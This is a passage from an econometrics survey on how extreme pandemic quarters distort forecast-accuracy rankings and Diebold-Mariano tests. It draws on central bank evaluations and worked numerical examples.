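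A plot of the squared errors would show whether a few quarters decide the ranking. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* dates its COVID period by when the largest squared error of any model exceeded five times the sample median. The resulting period, 2020Q1 to 2021Q4, is longer than the two quarters most people have in mind. Such a rule finds quarters that were hard to forecast, which may not be the quarters that decided the ranking.

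### Leaving quarters out

The last check drops one quarter at a time and recomputes the ratio from the others:

$$R_{-s} = \frac{\sum_{t \ne s} e^2_{\text{model},t}}{\sum_{t \ne s} e^2_{\text{benchmark},t}} .$$

In the example, dropping any ordinary quarter leaves the ratio at 0.82, and dropping quarter 60 raises it to 1.50. A researcher can report the range of the 80 ratios in one line, with the date of the quarter that produces the extreme value.

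Leaving out one quarter at a time can miss the influence of quarters that come in pairs, as they did in 2020. Suppose the example had two shock quarters and 78 ordinary ones. The complex model's relative MSFE would be 0.67. Dropping either shock quarter would raise it only to 0.82, so the complex model would still rank first, but dropping both would raise it to 1.50 and reverse the ranking. The check should therefore also leave out the fall and the rebound together. With a target such as growth over four quarters, it has to leave out all five forecasts that the two quarters affect.

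To find the smallest set of quarters that reverses an MSFE ranking, the researcher removes the winner's most favourable quarter, then the next, until the sum of the differentials changes sign. This avoids trying every combination, and the number of quarters removed is worth reporting. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) applies a similar idea to empirical studies and finds that removing less than 1% of the sample can reverse some results from high-profile economics papers, even when standard errors are small. Forecast comparisons are fragile to begin with, since one quarter is more than 1% of an 80-quarter window.

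None of these checks removes the effect of 2020 on the models' parameters, and so on their errors in later years.

### The New York Fed's nowcasts

The original Staff Nowcast is an example of how one quarter can reverse a ranking. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares it with a historical mean, the average of US growth since 1970 as known at the time. The paper uses 21 weekly nowcasts for each quarter from 2002Q1 to 2020Q2, the first made 20 weeks before BEA's first estimate and the last in the week BEA released that estimate. The New York Fed reconstructed the nowcasts from before 2016 using historical data vintages. The paper measures forecast errors against BEA's second estimate of growth, at annual rates.

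The table gives the nowcast's MSFE relative to the historical mean's. The recessions are 2007Q4–2009Q2 and the first two quarters of 2020.

| Weeks before the first estimate | Expansions | Recession of 2007–09 | Both recessions | All quarters to 2019 | All quarters to 2020Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

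At 20 weeks, the historical mean was more accurate than the nowcast over the 72 quarters to the end of 2019, but adding the next two quarters put the nowcast ahead. The MSFEs imply that the CSSFED went from about −57 at the end of 2019 to about +87 two quarters later. Siliverstovs's plot shows that 2020Q2 alone caused the reversal, and without that quarter the historical mean would still be ahead.

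The ranking also reversed at 19 and 18 weeks. At 20 weeks, it reversed whether Siliverstovs used BEA's first, second, third or latest figures. This agreement adds little evidence, because every version contains the same quarter.

At 10 weeks, the nowcast had already taken the lead during the financial crisis, and 2020 only enlarged that lead. In the final week, the two forecasts were about equally accurate in expansions, and the nowcast's whole advantage came from recessions. The result for expansions depends a little on the data release, with the final nowcast's relative MSFE at 0.91 against BEA's first estimate and 1.07 against the latest data.

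Including 2020 also changes whether nowcasts improve as data arrive. Up to 2019 they did, and their MSFE fell from 5.6 at 20 weeks to 2.2 in the final week. With 2020 included, the MSFE is lowest at seven weeks, at 3.7, and rises to 6.8 in the final week. This rise reflects 2020Q2, when the nowcasts were close to the outcome in May and then moved away from it, rather than a general tendency for the last weeks of data to make the model worse.

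### The euro area factor model

The pandemic supplied most of the evidence in the euro area study but did not change the conclusion. Siliverstovs forecast 59 quarters, from 2006Q1 to 2020Q3, making each forecast at the start of the month after the quarter ended. He used data as published in November 2020, so the earlier forecasts rest on revised figures, but he cut the data off at each forecast date to imitate what a forecaster would have had. The table adds a second-order autoregression, which forecasts growth from its last two values. All ratios are relative to the historical mean.

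| Relative MSFE | Expansions | Recessions | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, to 2019Q4 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Factor model, to 2020Q3 | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Autoregression, to 2019Q4 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Autoregression, to 2020Q3 | 1.22 | 3.08 | 3.06 |

The first three quarters of 2020 account for about 92% of the factor model's total lead in squared errors. Its full-sample ratio hardly changed when these quarters were added because the model had already led by a similar proportion in the two earlier recessions. Leaving out 2020 therefore does not change the ranking, but leaving out all three recessions does.

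The ratio of 1.33 in expansions reflects a small absolute difference. The factor model's MSFE of 0.088 and the benchmark's 0.066 correspond to typical misses of 0.30 and 0.26 percentage points of quarterly growth. Over 45 expansion quarters, the factor model's squared errors exceeded the benchmark's by a total of about 1. In the 11 recession quarters before 2020, they were lower by a total of about 17. A user who expects any recession at all could reasonably accept slightly larger errors in expansions.

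The autoregression shows the effect of a single quarter more clearly. When Siliverstovs estimated it on data that included 2020Q2, its parameters became explosive, and it forecast a fall of 17.8% for 2020Q3, when GDP rose by more than 12%. That one miss accounts for about 88% of its total squared error over 59 quarters. The factor model's MSFE relative to the autoregression is 0.12 with 2020Q3 and about 0.6 without it. The factor model is more accurate either way, but the 0.12 mostly reflects the autoregression's explosive estimates.

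The factor model's parameters also changed a lot. The model forecast −4.8% for the second quarter of 2020 and +5.1% for the third. When Siliverstovs froze the parameters at their pre-pandemic values, the forecasts were −3.7% and +2.7%, further from the outcomes in both quarters. With those forecasts, the relative MSFE for the full sample would be about 0.55 instead of 0.38. Including the pandemic data in estimation thus helped this model during the shock, but this comparison does not show how the same parameters would perform in a calm period afterwards.

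### Simple models in ordinary times

Forecast accuracy was known to differ between expansions and recessions well before the pandemic. Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared many models of US output growth, using only the information available when each forecast was made. Simple autoregressive models were the most accurate in expansions. Most models forecast poorly in recessions, when the best was a factor model that allows the economy to switch between expansion and recession. It forecast better than the Blue Chip survey, particularly on when output fell and by how much. Chauvet and Potter conclude that forecasters could gain a lot from using separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes.

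Two later studies support this. *Assessing nowcast accuracy of US GDP growth in real time*, also by Siliverstovs, re-examined a mixed-frequency model that had reduced the RMSFE by up to 22% relative to an autoregression over 1985–2011. The reduction was almost 60% in recessions, while in expansions the autoregression did about as well. *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) extended the comparison to 216 US series, forecast from 1985 to 2018. For at least two thirds of the series, the full-sample comparison overstated factor models' relative accuracy in expansions and understated it in recessions.

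None of these samples includes 2020, so the pattern does not depend on the pandemic. Including 2020 changes the weight of the recession quarters in the average. The diagnostics can help researchers choose between reporting the two phases separately and removing the pandemic, but they do not determine the choice.

### Skill or luck in a crisis

The diagnostics show which quarters produced a model's lead. They cannot show whether that lead came from a sound method or from chance, because a good forecast of one shock looks the same in a CSSFED either way. Formal tests, such as those Iacone and colleagues apply to the first three quarters of 2020, can establish that a model's relative performance changed, but not why.

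It helps to look at the forecasts themselves. At 20 weeks before the release, in mid-March 2020, the New York Fed model gave no sign of a severe recession, and its nowcast still gained enough in 2020Q2 to reverse the ranking. The algebra of squared errors explains how. If the benchmark forecasts $b$, the model forecasts $m$ and the outcome is $y$, then

$$d = (y-b)^2 - (y-m)^2 = (b-m)(b+m-2y).$$

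With an outcome of −31.7% and two forecasts of slightly positive growth, the second bracket is about 67. Each point by which the model's forecast was lower than the benchmark's therefore reduced its squared error by about 67 compared with the benchmark's. A difference of only about two points, between forecasts that both missed by more than 30, was enough to produce the gain of about 143 over the two pandemic quarters. Any forecaster who was slightly more pessimistic than average in March 2020, for whatever reason, would have had the same gain. Under absolute error, the gain would have been about two.

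The 10-week result is better evidence of skill, since by late May the model included data from the lockdowns and its nowcast was close to the outcome. But the nowcast rose as more data arrived, and the final figure of about −14%, which the blog The Money Illusion recorded at the time, was 18 points too high. Since more data about the same quarter made the nowcast so much less accurate, part of its accuracy in May was probably a coincidence of timing.

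The case for the euro area factor model is stronger. It forecast about 40% of both the fall and the rebound, while the historical mean predicted roughly no change. It used monthly figures on production, trade, orders and sentiment that come out before GDP, an advantage it would also have in another recession. It was also more accurate than the historical mean in the financial crisis and the European debt crisis. But quarters within a recession share the same causes, so the evidence amounts to three episodes rather than 14 separate quarters.

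Welch and Goyal faced the same problem with the oil shock of 1973–1975, on which many equity premium models depended for their apparent success. For a model based on the ratio of dividends to share prices, the oil shock accounted for more than half of the gain even in the model's best period, 1937 to 1984. Welch and Goyal saw a reason to discount the episode, since the important years were consecutive and unusual and so were not independent draws. But they also saw a reason to keep it, since nobody can identify such periods in advance without a model, and a good forecast of a large shock is valuable.

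With later data, Welch and Goyal found that no model seemed to have performed well in annual forecasts in the 30 years after the oil shock. They therefore look for a CSSFED line that drifts upward over the whole sample, including the most recent decades, and not just in one short episode. For a model that gained its lead in 2020, the comparable check is whether its CSSFED has kept rising since then, a period that so far covers about six years.

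## Keeping, removing or separating the pandemic quarters

A researcher who knows that a few quarters determine the ranking can keep them in the average, remove them, score them separately, or publish results with and without them. The choice depends largely on how often she expects such quarters to occur.

### The assumption behind each choice

Let $\pi$ be the share of future quarters that will resemble the shock. A model's expected loss is then

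$$L(\pi) = (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + \pi\,L_{\text{shock}} .$$

In the invented 80-quarter example, the simple model has losses of 1.0 in ordinary quarters and 144 in the shock quarter, and the complex model has losses of 1.5 and 64. Keeping the shock quarter in the average sets $\pi$ to 1/80, and removing it sets $\pi$ to zero.

| One shock quarter expected | Simple model | Complex model | Complex relative to simple |
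|---|---|---|---|
| Never (quarter removed) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Every 100 years | 1.36 | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Every 40 years | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Every 20 years (quarter kept) | 2.79 | 2.28 | 0.82 |

The argument for keeping every quarter is that forecasts matter most in a crisis. Removing the pandemic quarter also sets $\pi$ to zero, which assumes that such quarters never happen, and that is hard to defend after 2020.

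The weight of 1/80 is also hard to defend, because it depends on the length of the evaluation window. The same quarter would get a weight of 1/40 in a ten-year window and 1/240 in a sixty-year one, although the window's length doesn't affect the risk of another pandemic.

Publishing $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $L_{\text{shock}}$ side by side lets readers supply their own $\pi$. This is the best default and requires one extra column. However, $L_{\text{shock}}$ rests on a single episode, and the next crisis may favour a different model.

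### The case for removing a brief episode

Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability from the evaluation. They accept that forecasts matter most in crises, but argue that a huge, brief shock can hide a difference between two forecasts that would otherwise be clear.

In their comparison of professional forecasters with a naive forecast of no growth, the professionals' relative MSFE was 0.22 up to 2019 and 0.16 with 2020 included, but only the first lead was statistically significant. (They label the underlying averages as RMSEs. The largest loss differential they report, 96.84, is too small to fit that label, so the figures must be MSFEs.)

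Excluding 2020 restored the statistical significance of the ranking here without changing the ranking itself. Iacone and colleagues deliberately chose a poor benchmark so that the right answer was known in advance, which makes the example good evidence that exclusion helps a test detect a real difference. It gives little evidence about cases such as the New York Fed's nowcasts 20 weeks ahead, where leaving out one quarter reverses the ranking. There, exclusion changes the question from which forecast was more accurate to which is more accurate in ordinary times. Both questions are reasonable, but a table should make clear which one its results address.

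It is also unclear where to stop excluding data. Iacone and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis may weaken tests in the same way, though less severely. With that recession removed too, the comparison would cover only calm periods. In Siliverstovs's euro area study, this would change the factor model from a clear winner to a loser. Iacone and colleagues leave the three pandemic quarters out of the average but examine them separately, with tests designed for brief episodes.

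### Splitting by outcome and the forecaster's dilemma

Siliverstovs keeps every quarter and reports expansions and recessions separately. The main objection to separating them is what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only on disasters that happened, the best strategy is to always predict disaster.

Suppose GDP grows by 2% in 90 of 100 quarters and falls by 4% in the other 10. A warning indicator, such as a survey of firms' orders, lights up before 15 of the quarters, and 8 of those turn out to be recessions. The other 2 recessions come without warning. Four people forecast growth:

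- The optimist always forecasts +2%.
- The alarmist always forecasts −4%.
- The averager always forecasts the long-run mean, +1.4%.
- The indicator-watcher forecasts −1.2% after a warning and +1.86% otherwise, which are the mean outcomes in each case.

| MSFE | Expansions | Recessions | All quarters | After a warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0 | 36 | 3.60 | 19.2 | 0.85 |
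| Alarmist | 36 | 0 | 32.40 | 16.8 | 35.15 |
| Averager | 0.36 | 29.2 | 3.24 | 15.7 | 1.04 |
| Indicator-watcher | 0.81 | 13.1 | 2.05 | 9.0 | 0.83 |

The alarmist has a perfect record in recessions and the optimist has a perfect record in expansions, although neither knows anything about the economy. The indicator-watcher, who uses the available information as well as anyone could, wins neither column but has the lowest MSFE overall. The reason is that the best forecast for a chosen set of outcomes $R$ is the mean within that set:

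$$\arg\min_x E\left[(Y-x)^2 \mid Y \in R\right] = E\left[\,Y \mid Y \in R\,\right].$$

To use that forecast, a person would have to know beforehand that the outcome will be in $R$.

This objection has less force against Siliverstovs's own work, because he reports both phases and nobody designed the models to look good in one of them. A reader who checks both phases will not be misled by the alarmist. But she may wrongly conclude that the averager is the better choice in normal times, because the indicator-watcher's MSFE relative to the averager is 2.26 in expansions and 0.45 in recessions. The euro area factor model shows a similar pattern. In the 85 quarters without a warning, which are the closest a forecaster can come to identifying normal times in advance, the indicator-watcher is still more accurate. Its error is larger in expansions because the indicator that warns of most recessions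 also gives false alarms.

The same objection applies to removing the pandemic, because this also selects quarters by their outcome. In the example, removing the ten recessions leaves the optimist with a perfect score. Similarly, removing 2020 because it was extreme favors models that gave no weight to an extreme event.

### Conditioning on what forecasters knew

The usual response to this dilemma is to group quarters by the information available at the time of the forecast, as in the last two columns of the table. The indicator-watcher performs best in both columns, and always predicting the worst does not help the alarmist.

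Giacomini and White (2006) turned this idea into a test in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. The ordinary comparison asks whether the average loss differential is zero. Theirs asks whether anything known $h$ quarters earlier could have predicted the differential:

$$\text{unconditional: } E[d_t] = 0, \qquad \text{conditional: } E\left[d_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-h}\right] = 0 .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{t-h}$ is all the information available at the forecast date. In practice the researcher picks a few variables from it, such as a constant and the warning indicator, and puts them in a vector $z_{t-h}$. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the test statistic is

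$$W = T\,\bar{m}'\,\hat{\Omega}^{-1}\,\bar{m}, \qquad \bar{m} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t-1}\,d_t ,$$

where $\hat{\Omega}$ estimates the variance of the products $z_{t-1}d_t$. If neither forecast has a predictable advantage, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables in $z$. A large value means that the variables help to predict which forecast will do better. The researcher can then regress $d_t$ on them and use the fitted value to choose a model for the next quarter. Two forecasts with the same average loss can fail this test if one is better after a warning and the other is better without one.

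Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, let relative accuracy change when an economic variable $s$ crosses a threshold $\gamma$:

$$d_t = \mu_1\,\mathbb{1}\{s_{t-h} \le \gamma\} + \mu_2\,\mathbb{1}\{s_{t-h} > \gamma\} + u_t .$$

They estimate the threshold from the data instead of fixing it by hand. For US share returns, forecasts using the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates) were no better than the benchmark on average, but significantly better when GDP growth was low. Indicators such as job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improved forecasts of industrial production when financial conditions were tight. These results suggest a rule that a forecaster can follow, which a split by recession dates does not provide.

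The approach is less useful for the pandemic itself. The usual indicators looked ordinary in January 2020, so a forecast of 2020Q2 made that month is grouped with the ordinary forecasts despite its enormous error. A nowcast of the same quarter made in May is grouped with the crisis forecasts. The extreme loss differentials remain in the data either way, and they can dominate a group of quarters even more easily than they dominate the whole window. If the shock quarter of the invented example falls in a group with nine ordinary quarters, the group's average differential is (80 − 4.5)/10, or about +7.6, and the shock quarter accounts for all of the lead.

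The researcher also has to choose the conditioning variable. Looking back at 2020 and picking the one series that happened to move in February reintroduces hindsight.

### Comparing only with benchmarks that faced the same shock

The Bank of England gives another reason to keep the pandemic quarters in some comparisons. Its 2026 evaluation generally leaves them out of its statistics for GDP growth, but includes them when it compares the Bank's GDP forecasts with those of other forecasters and models, on the grounds that higher uncertainty affects all of them equally. On this view, the ratio of two forecasters' errors already accounts for how hard the period was to forecast.

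A ratio does allow for the general difficulty of a period, but it doesn't stop a few quarters from deciding the result. It also assumes that the shock was equally hard for everyone, and the Bank's own figures cast doubt on that. Over 2015–2025, its RMSFE for GDP growth in the current quarter was about 0.3 times that of an autoregression. For unemployment in the current quarter, it was about three times as high. (The Bank publishes the inverse ratios, 3.2 and 0.3.)

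Both results come largely from the pandemic. The Bank credits its lead on GDP to staff judgement, which was especially valuable when the usual relationships broke down. For unemployment, it partly blames repeated changes to the end date of the government's furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of workers who had been sent home. Its forecasts assumed the scheme would end on the announced date. An autoregression does not account for furlough and extrapolates recent unemployment, which was more accurate in this case.

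Readers can roughly calculate from the published RMSFEs how much of the Bank's squared error in current-quarter forecasts came from the eight forecasts made in 2020 and 2021.

| Current-quarter RMSFE, percentage points | 2015–19 | 2022–25 | 2015–25 | Share of squared error from 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | about 70% |
| Wage growth | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | about 60% |
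| Unemployment rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | over 90% |

The Bank singles out GDP because it was exceptionally volatile. By this measure, the case for giving unemployment special treatment is at least as strong, but the Bank includes the pandemic in all its unemployment results for 2015–2025.

The benchmarks also differ in how they handle the pandemic data. According to Abiry and colleagues, the autoregression uses fat-tailed errors and no pandemic dummy variables, while the Bayesian VAR uses the method of *Pandemic Priors*. Some of the gap between the Bank and each benchmark may therefore reflect the treatment of the pandemic data rather than the model.

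Comparing the Bank of England with other forecasters still helps show whether a fall in accuracy is one forecaster's fault. The Bank's RMSFE for inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. But outside forecasters did slightly worse over the whole decade, and Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting found a similar deterioration at other major central banks.

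### What central banks have done in practice

The Bank of England's evaluation report keeps the pandemic quarters unless it states otherwise, but it generally removes 2020Q1 to 2022Q2 from the GDP statistics. Its table of GDP accuracy is an exception and gives results for all years, for 2015–19 and for 2022–25. The RMSFEs one year ahead are 5.1, 0.5 and 1.5 points respectively. The all-years figure alone would make the Bank's GDP forecasts look nearly useless, while the 2015–19 figure alone would lead readers to expect far too much accuracy.

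The exclusion applies to tests of bias and to most tests of efficiency. A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with information available at the time. One such test regresses outcomes on forecasts,

$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\hat{y}_{t+h|t} + u_{t+h},$$

and checks whether $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$. If not, adding a constant or rescaling the forecasts would have made them more accurate. A single collapse can strongly affect $\beta_1$, which is a good reason to leave it out.

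Abiry and colleagues describe the same tests in their technical paper but give the excluded period as 2020Q1 to 2022Q1, which is one calendar quarter shorter. Both documents report the same p-values for GDP growth to two decimal places, at 0.05 for the current quarter and 0.00, 0.09 and 0.04 for one, two and three years ahead. Either the extra quarter hardly affects the results, or both sets of tests used the same sample and one of the dates is wrong.

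The GDP forecasts show evidence of inefficiency even when the pandemic is excluded. The p-values for the Bank's one-year-ahead and three-year-ahead forecasts are both below 5%, so the data fit badly with efficient forecasts. This evidence rests on fewer forecasts than the evidence for inflation, though. Three years ahead, the exclusion leaves 22 forecasts of GDP growth, compared with 31 of inflation.

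Another efficiency test in the same table of the report checks whether changes to a forecast predict its later error. The table's notes list the tests that exclude the pandemic for GDP, and this one is not among them. The GDP forecasts fail this test for the current quarter and one year ahead. The tests in the GDP column therefore use different samples, and only some of the failures come from samples that exclude 2020.

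The large errors in the Bank's "post-Covid" column come partly from forecasts made before the pandemic. The Bank describes its 2022–25 sample by forecast date, as it does its 2015–19 sample, but this does not fit the figures. Inflation was on average 3.8 points above the three-year-ahead forecasts. The few such forecasts made from 2022 onwards that have known outcomes could have been that far off only if they had predicted inflation near zero. The sample must instead consist of outcomes from 2022 onwards, so it includes forecasts made in 2019.

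Separating the periods was most informative for wages. The Bank's one-year-ahead forecasts of wage growth were on average 0.5 percentage points too high in 2015–19 and 2.7 points too low in 2022–25. Over the whole decade they were 0.9 points too low on average, which is not close to the error in either period. If the Bank had dropped the later years as abnormal, it would have corrected its forecasts downward when recent ones had been too low.

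The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology*, which documents the Bank's published software, recommends always including benchmarks but sets no rule for pandemic quarters. Anyone who applies the software to other forecasts therefore has to decide whether to keep, remove or separate those quarters. In its report, the Bank warns that some of its efficiency tests, which check for links between errors in one variable and forecasts of another, are highly sensitive to the sample period and to the exclusion of outliers.

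The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has relied more on separation. In *Evaluating the Reserve Bank's forecasting performance*, Bohm and Sing (2022) ran their tests on the full sample and on a ten-year rolling window, and looked at broad performance in four distinct periods. They assessed accuracy relative to other forecasters during the pandemic qualitatively, which is sensible when a period contains too few forecasts for a meaningful test.

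The bank's later evaluation, Knowles and Patel's *Forecasting performance in the post-COVID-19 disinflation period*, treats February 2020 to August 2022 as a separate COVID-19 period. Errors rose sharply in that period, as they did for private forecasters and other central banks, and have been close to their earlier levels since November 2022. Unemployment forecasts were more accurate than those for other variables in most of the sample, but not during the pandemic, much as in the UK.

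Reporting the periods separately also revealed a problem that outlasted the shock, which an evaluation ending in 2019 would have missed. Forecasts of inflation in goods and services that face little foreign competition have been too low for most of the time since 2020. Knowles and Patel think that the bank underestimated pressure on the economy's capacity, and that its models and judgement did not handle the pandemic's effects on supply well. They also conclude that forecasts are less accurate when a shock is very large, persistent and unlike anything in the country's modern data, which begin in the late 1980s. This is a reason to be cautious about $L_{\text{shock}}$, whichever model had the smaller loss in 2020.

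### The cut-off dates are a free choice

Every option except keeping all the data requires start and end dates for the pandemic, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

| Period removed or set apart | Length | Where |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | 4 months | Schorfheide and Song, in estimation only |
| 2020Q1 to 2020Q3 | 3 quarters | Iacone and colleagues, nominal GDP |
| All of 2020 | 4 quarters | *LGB+*, inflation |
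| 2020 and 2021 | 8 quarters | *LGB+*, GDP, unemployment and industrial production |
| 2020Q1 to 2022Q1 | 9 quarters | Abiry and colleagues, GDP growth |
| 2020Q1 to 2022Q2 | 10 quarters | Bank of England, GDP growth |
| February 2020 to August 2022 | 31 months | Knowles and Patel, all variables |

Some of the differences in which quarters are excluded have good reasons. The Bank of England's forecasts of growth over four quarters need a longer exclusion than forecasts of quarterly growth, because a distorted quarter also affects the growth rate a year later, when it becomes the base. An exclusion that ends in 2022Q1 therefore treats the economy as distorted until early 2021. Official recession dates are a poor alternative for 2020. The US recession ended in the second quarter, so splitting by those dates puts the third quarter's record rebound among the expansions, where it would outweigh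 the ordinary quarters.

A researcher with this much freedom can often find dates that suit her model. Suppose a new model and a benchmark forecast the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024. In each of the 30 quarters outside the disturbance, the benchmark has a squared error of 1.0 and the new model 1.1. In the other 10, the new model is more accurate in some quarters and less accurate in others.

| Sum of squared errors | Benchmark | Model |
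|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary quarters | 30 | 33 |
| 2020Q1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2020Q2 | 100 | 70 |
| 2020Q3 | 80 | 100 |
| 2020Q4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2021 (four quarters) | 12 | 6 |
| 2022Q1 and 2022Q2 | 4 | 3 |

The model's relative MSFE then depends on the exclusion rule:

| Quarters removed | Quarters left | Relative MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.97 |
| 2020Q1 to 2020Q3 | 37 | 1.02 |
| All of 2020 | 36 | 0.91 |
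| 2020 and 2021 | 32 | 1.06 |
| 2020Q1 to 2022Q2 | 30 | 1.10 |

The best-performing model changes each time more quarters are excluded, until 2021 is removed too. All four exclusions have precedents in published work, so a researcher could remove 2020, cite a precedent, and report a 9% improvement. A researcher who tries a few windows and settles on the one in which the results "make sense" has made the same selection, even if she is not being dishonest.

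The best protection against choosing exclusion dates that favor one model is to fix the dates before computing any forecast errors and to base them on something other than those errors, such as how the target variable is built or when lockdowns ended. A central bank that publishes an evaluation every year can keep last year's dates. Readers of an academic paper cannot check whether the dates were fixed first, so it is more convincing to start the exclusion in 2020Q1, extend its end one quarter at a time through 2022Q4, and plot the relative MSFE for each end date. If a model has a real advantage in ordinary quarters, its relative MSFE will stay below 1 at most of the end dates.

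## Why the standard significance test misleads after an extreme quarter

After choosing which quarters to score, a researcher still has to judge whether the difference in accuracy between two models could be due to chance. Most researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). A single huge shock in the evaluation window can keep the test from detecting a real difference. If a series produces rare shocks that mostly favour one model, the test can instead indicate a difference that does not exist.

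### The statistic and its assumptions

The test compares the average loss differential with its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t .$$

A positive value favours the model over the benchmark. The term $\hat{\sigma}^2$ estimates the long-run variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{\infty}\gamma_l ,$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\gamma_l$ is the covariance between differentials $l$ quarters apart. If one model's good quarters tend to follow one another, these covariances are positive, and 80 quarters contain less information than 80 independent observations would. A short sample is too small to estimate every covariance, so the common Bartlett formula uses only the first few and gives the more distant ones less weight:

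$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{M}\frac{M-l}{M}\,\hat{\gamma}_l .$$

The researcher chooses the bandwidth $M$. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. It then falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of samples, so values outside that range count as significant at the 5% level.

In short samples, $\hat{\sigma}$ is a noisy estimate. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) gives larger critical values that allow for this noise. They matter even without a pandemic. When Iacone and colleagues simulated 80 quarters of moderately autocorrelated differentials, the usual test with a bandwidth of 3 rejected a true null hypothesis 11.8% of the time. With a bandwidth of 8 and the larger critical values, the rejection rate was 7.0%.

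The normal approximation also assumes that the differentials have the same mean in every period, covariances that depend only on the distance between periods, and a finite variance (Diebold 2012, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*). The average of many such differentials is close to normal as long as no single one dominates it. Diebold grants that these assumptions never hold exactly and advises researchers to check them, starting with a plot of the differentials.

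He also suggests that disturbances common to both forecasts may cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. Under squared loss, they did not cancel in 2020. The New York Fed's early nowcast was only slightly more accurate than the historical mean, but the difference between their losses was huge.

### One dominant quarter pulls the statistic towards 1

Suppose one quarter has a differential of $D$ and the other $T-1$ quarters have differentials of zero. Ignoring autocorrelation, the average, the sample variance and the standard error of the average are

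$$\bar{d} = \frac{D}{T}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{D^2}{T}, \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}} = \frac{|D|}{T} .$$

The statistic is exactly 1 or −1, whatever the size of $D$, because the extreme quarter adds as much to the standard error as to the lead.

In the invented example, the complex model is worse by 0.5 in each of 79 quarters and better by $D = 80$ in the shock quarter, so

$$\text{DM} = \frac{D - 79 \times 0.5}{D + 0.5} = \frac{40.5}{80.5} = 0.50 .$$

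With a gap of 800 the statistic would be 0.95, and with a gap of 8,000 it would be 0.995. No shock, however large, could make the complex model's lead significant.

The more worrying case is a model that really is better in ordinary quarters too. Suppose the complex model is better by 0.5 on average in 79 ordinary quarters, and the differentials have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows what happens as the differential in the 80th quarter grows.

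| Differential in the 80th quarter | Average lead | Standard error | DM statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 2.46 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 2.26 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
| 80 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 1.47 |
| 800 | 10.49 | 10.00 | 1.05 |

A moderately good quarter slightly strengthens the evidence for the model, but larger gains in that quarter make the model's lead less statistically significant. If the shock goes against the model, with a differential of −80, the test statistic drops from 2.25 to −0.49.

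Several extreme quarters help less than one might expect. With three equal differentials and zeros in all other quarters, the uncorrected statistic is about 1.8. If the three quarters are adjacent, as in 2020, they count more like a single event under the Bartlett formula, and the statistic falls to about 1.4 with a bandwidth of 2 and 1.1 with a bandwidth of 8.

### How large a shock has to be

Iacone and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a theorem. They write the loss differential as

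$$d_s = \frac{\delta_1}{\sqrt{T}} + \delta_2 T^{a} I_s + u_s ,$$

where $\delta_1$ sets a small, constant lead, $I_s$ equals 1 in a single quarter and 0 in all others, and $u_s$ is ordinary noise with long-run variance $\sigma^2$. The shock grows with the sample at a rate set by $a$. This is a mathematical device for describing shocks that are large relative to the sample, and it doesn't imply that longer samples have worse pandemics. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable, then as $T$ grows

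$$\text{DM} \to Z + \frac{\delta_1}{\sigma} \;\;\text{if } a < \tfrac12, \qquad |\text{DM}| \to 1 \;\;\text{if } a > \tfrac12, \qquad \text{DM} \to \frac{\sigma Z + \delta_1 + \delta_2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta_2^2}} \;\;\text{if } a = \tfrac12 .$$

The dividing line is at $\sqrt{T}$ because the noise in a sum of $T$ ordinary quarters is about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A shock much smaller than that barely affects the test, while a much larger one determines the result. In the table above, $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ is about 18, and the statistic starts to fall when the shock is between 10 and 20.

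The third formula also shows that a large shock can leave the test with little chance of detecting the complex model's lead. For the table's shock of 80, $\delta_1$ is 4.5 and $\delta_2$ is 8.9, so the statistic centres on 1.46 and varies from sample to sample only about a fifth as much as the test assumes. The test would then detect the lead in about 1% of samples, compared with about 61% without the shock.

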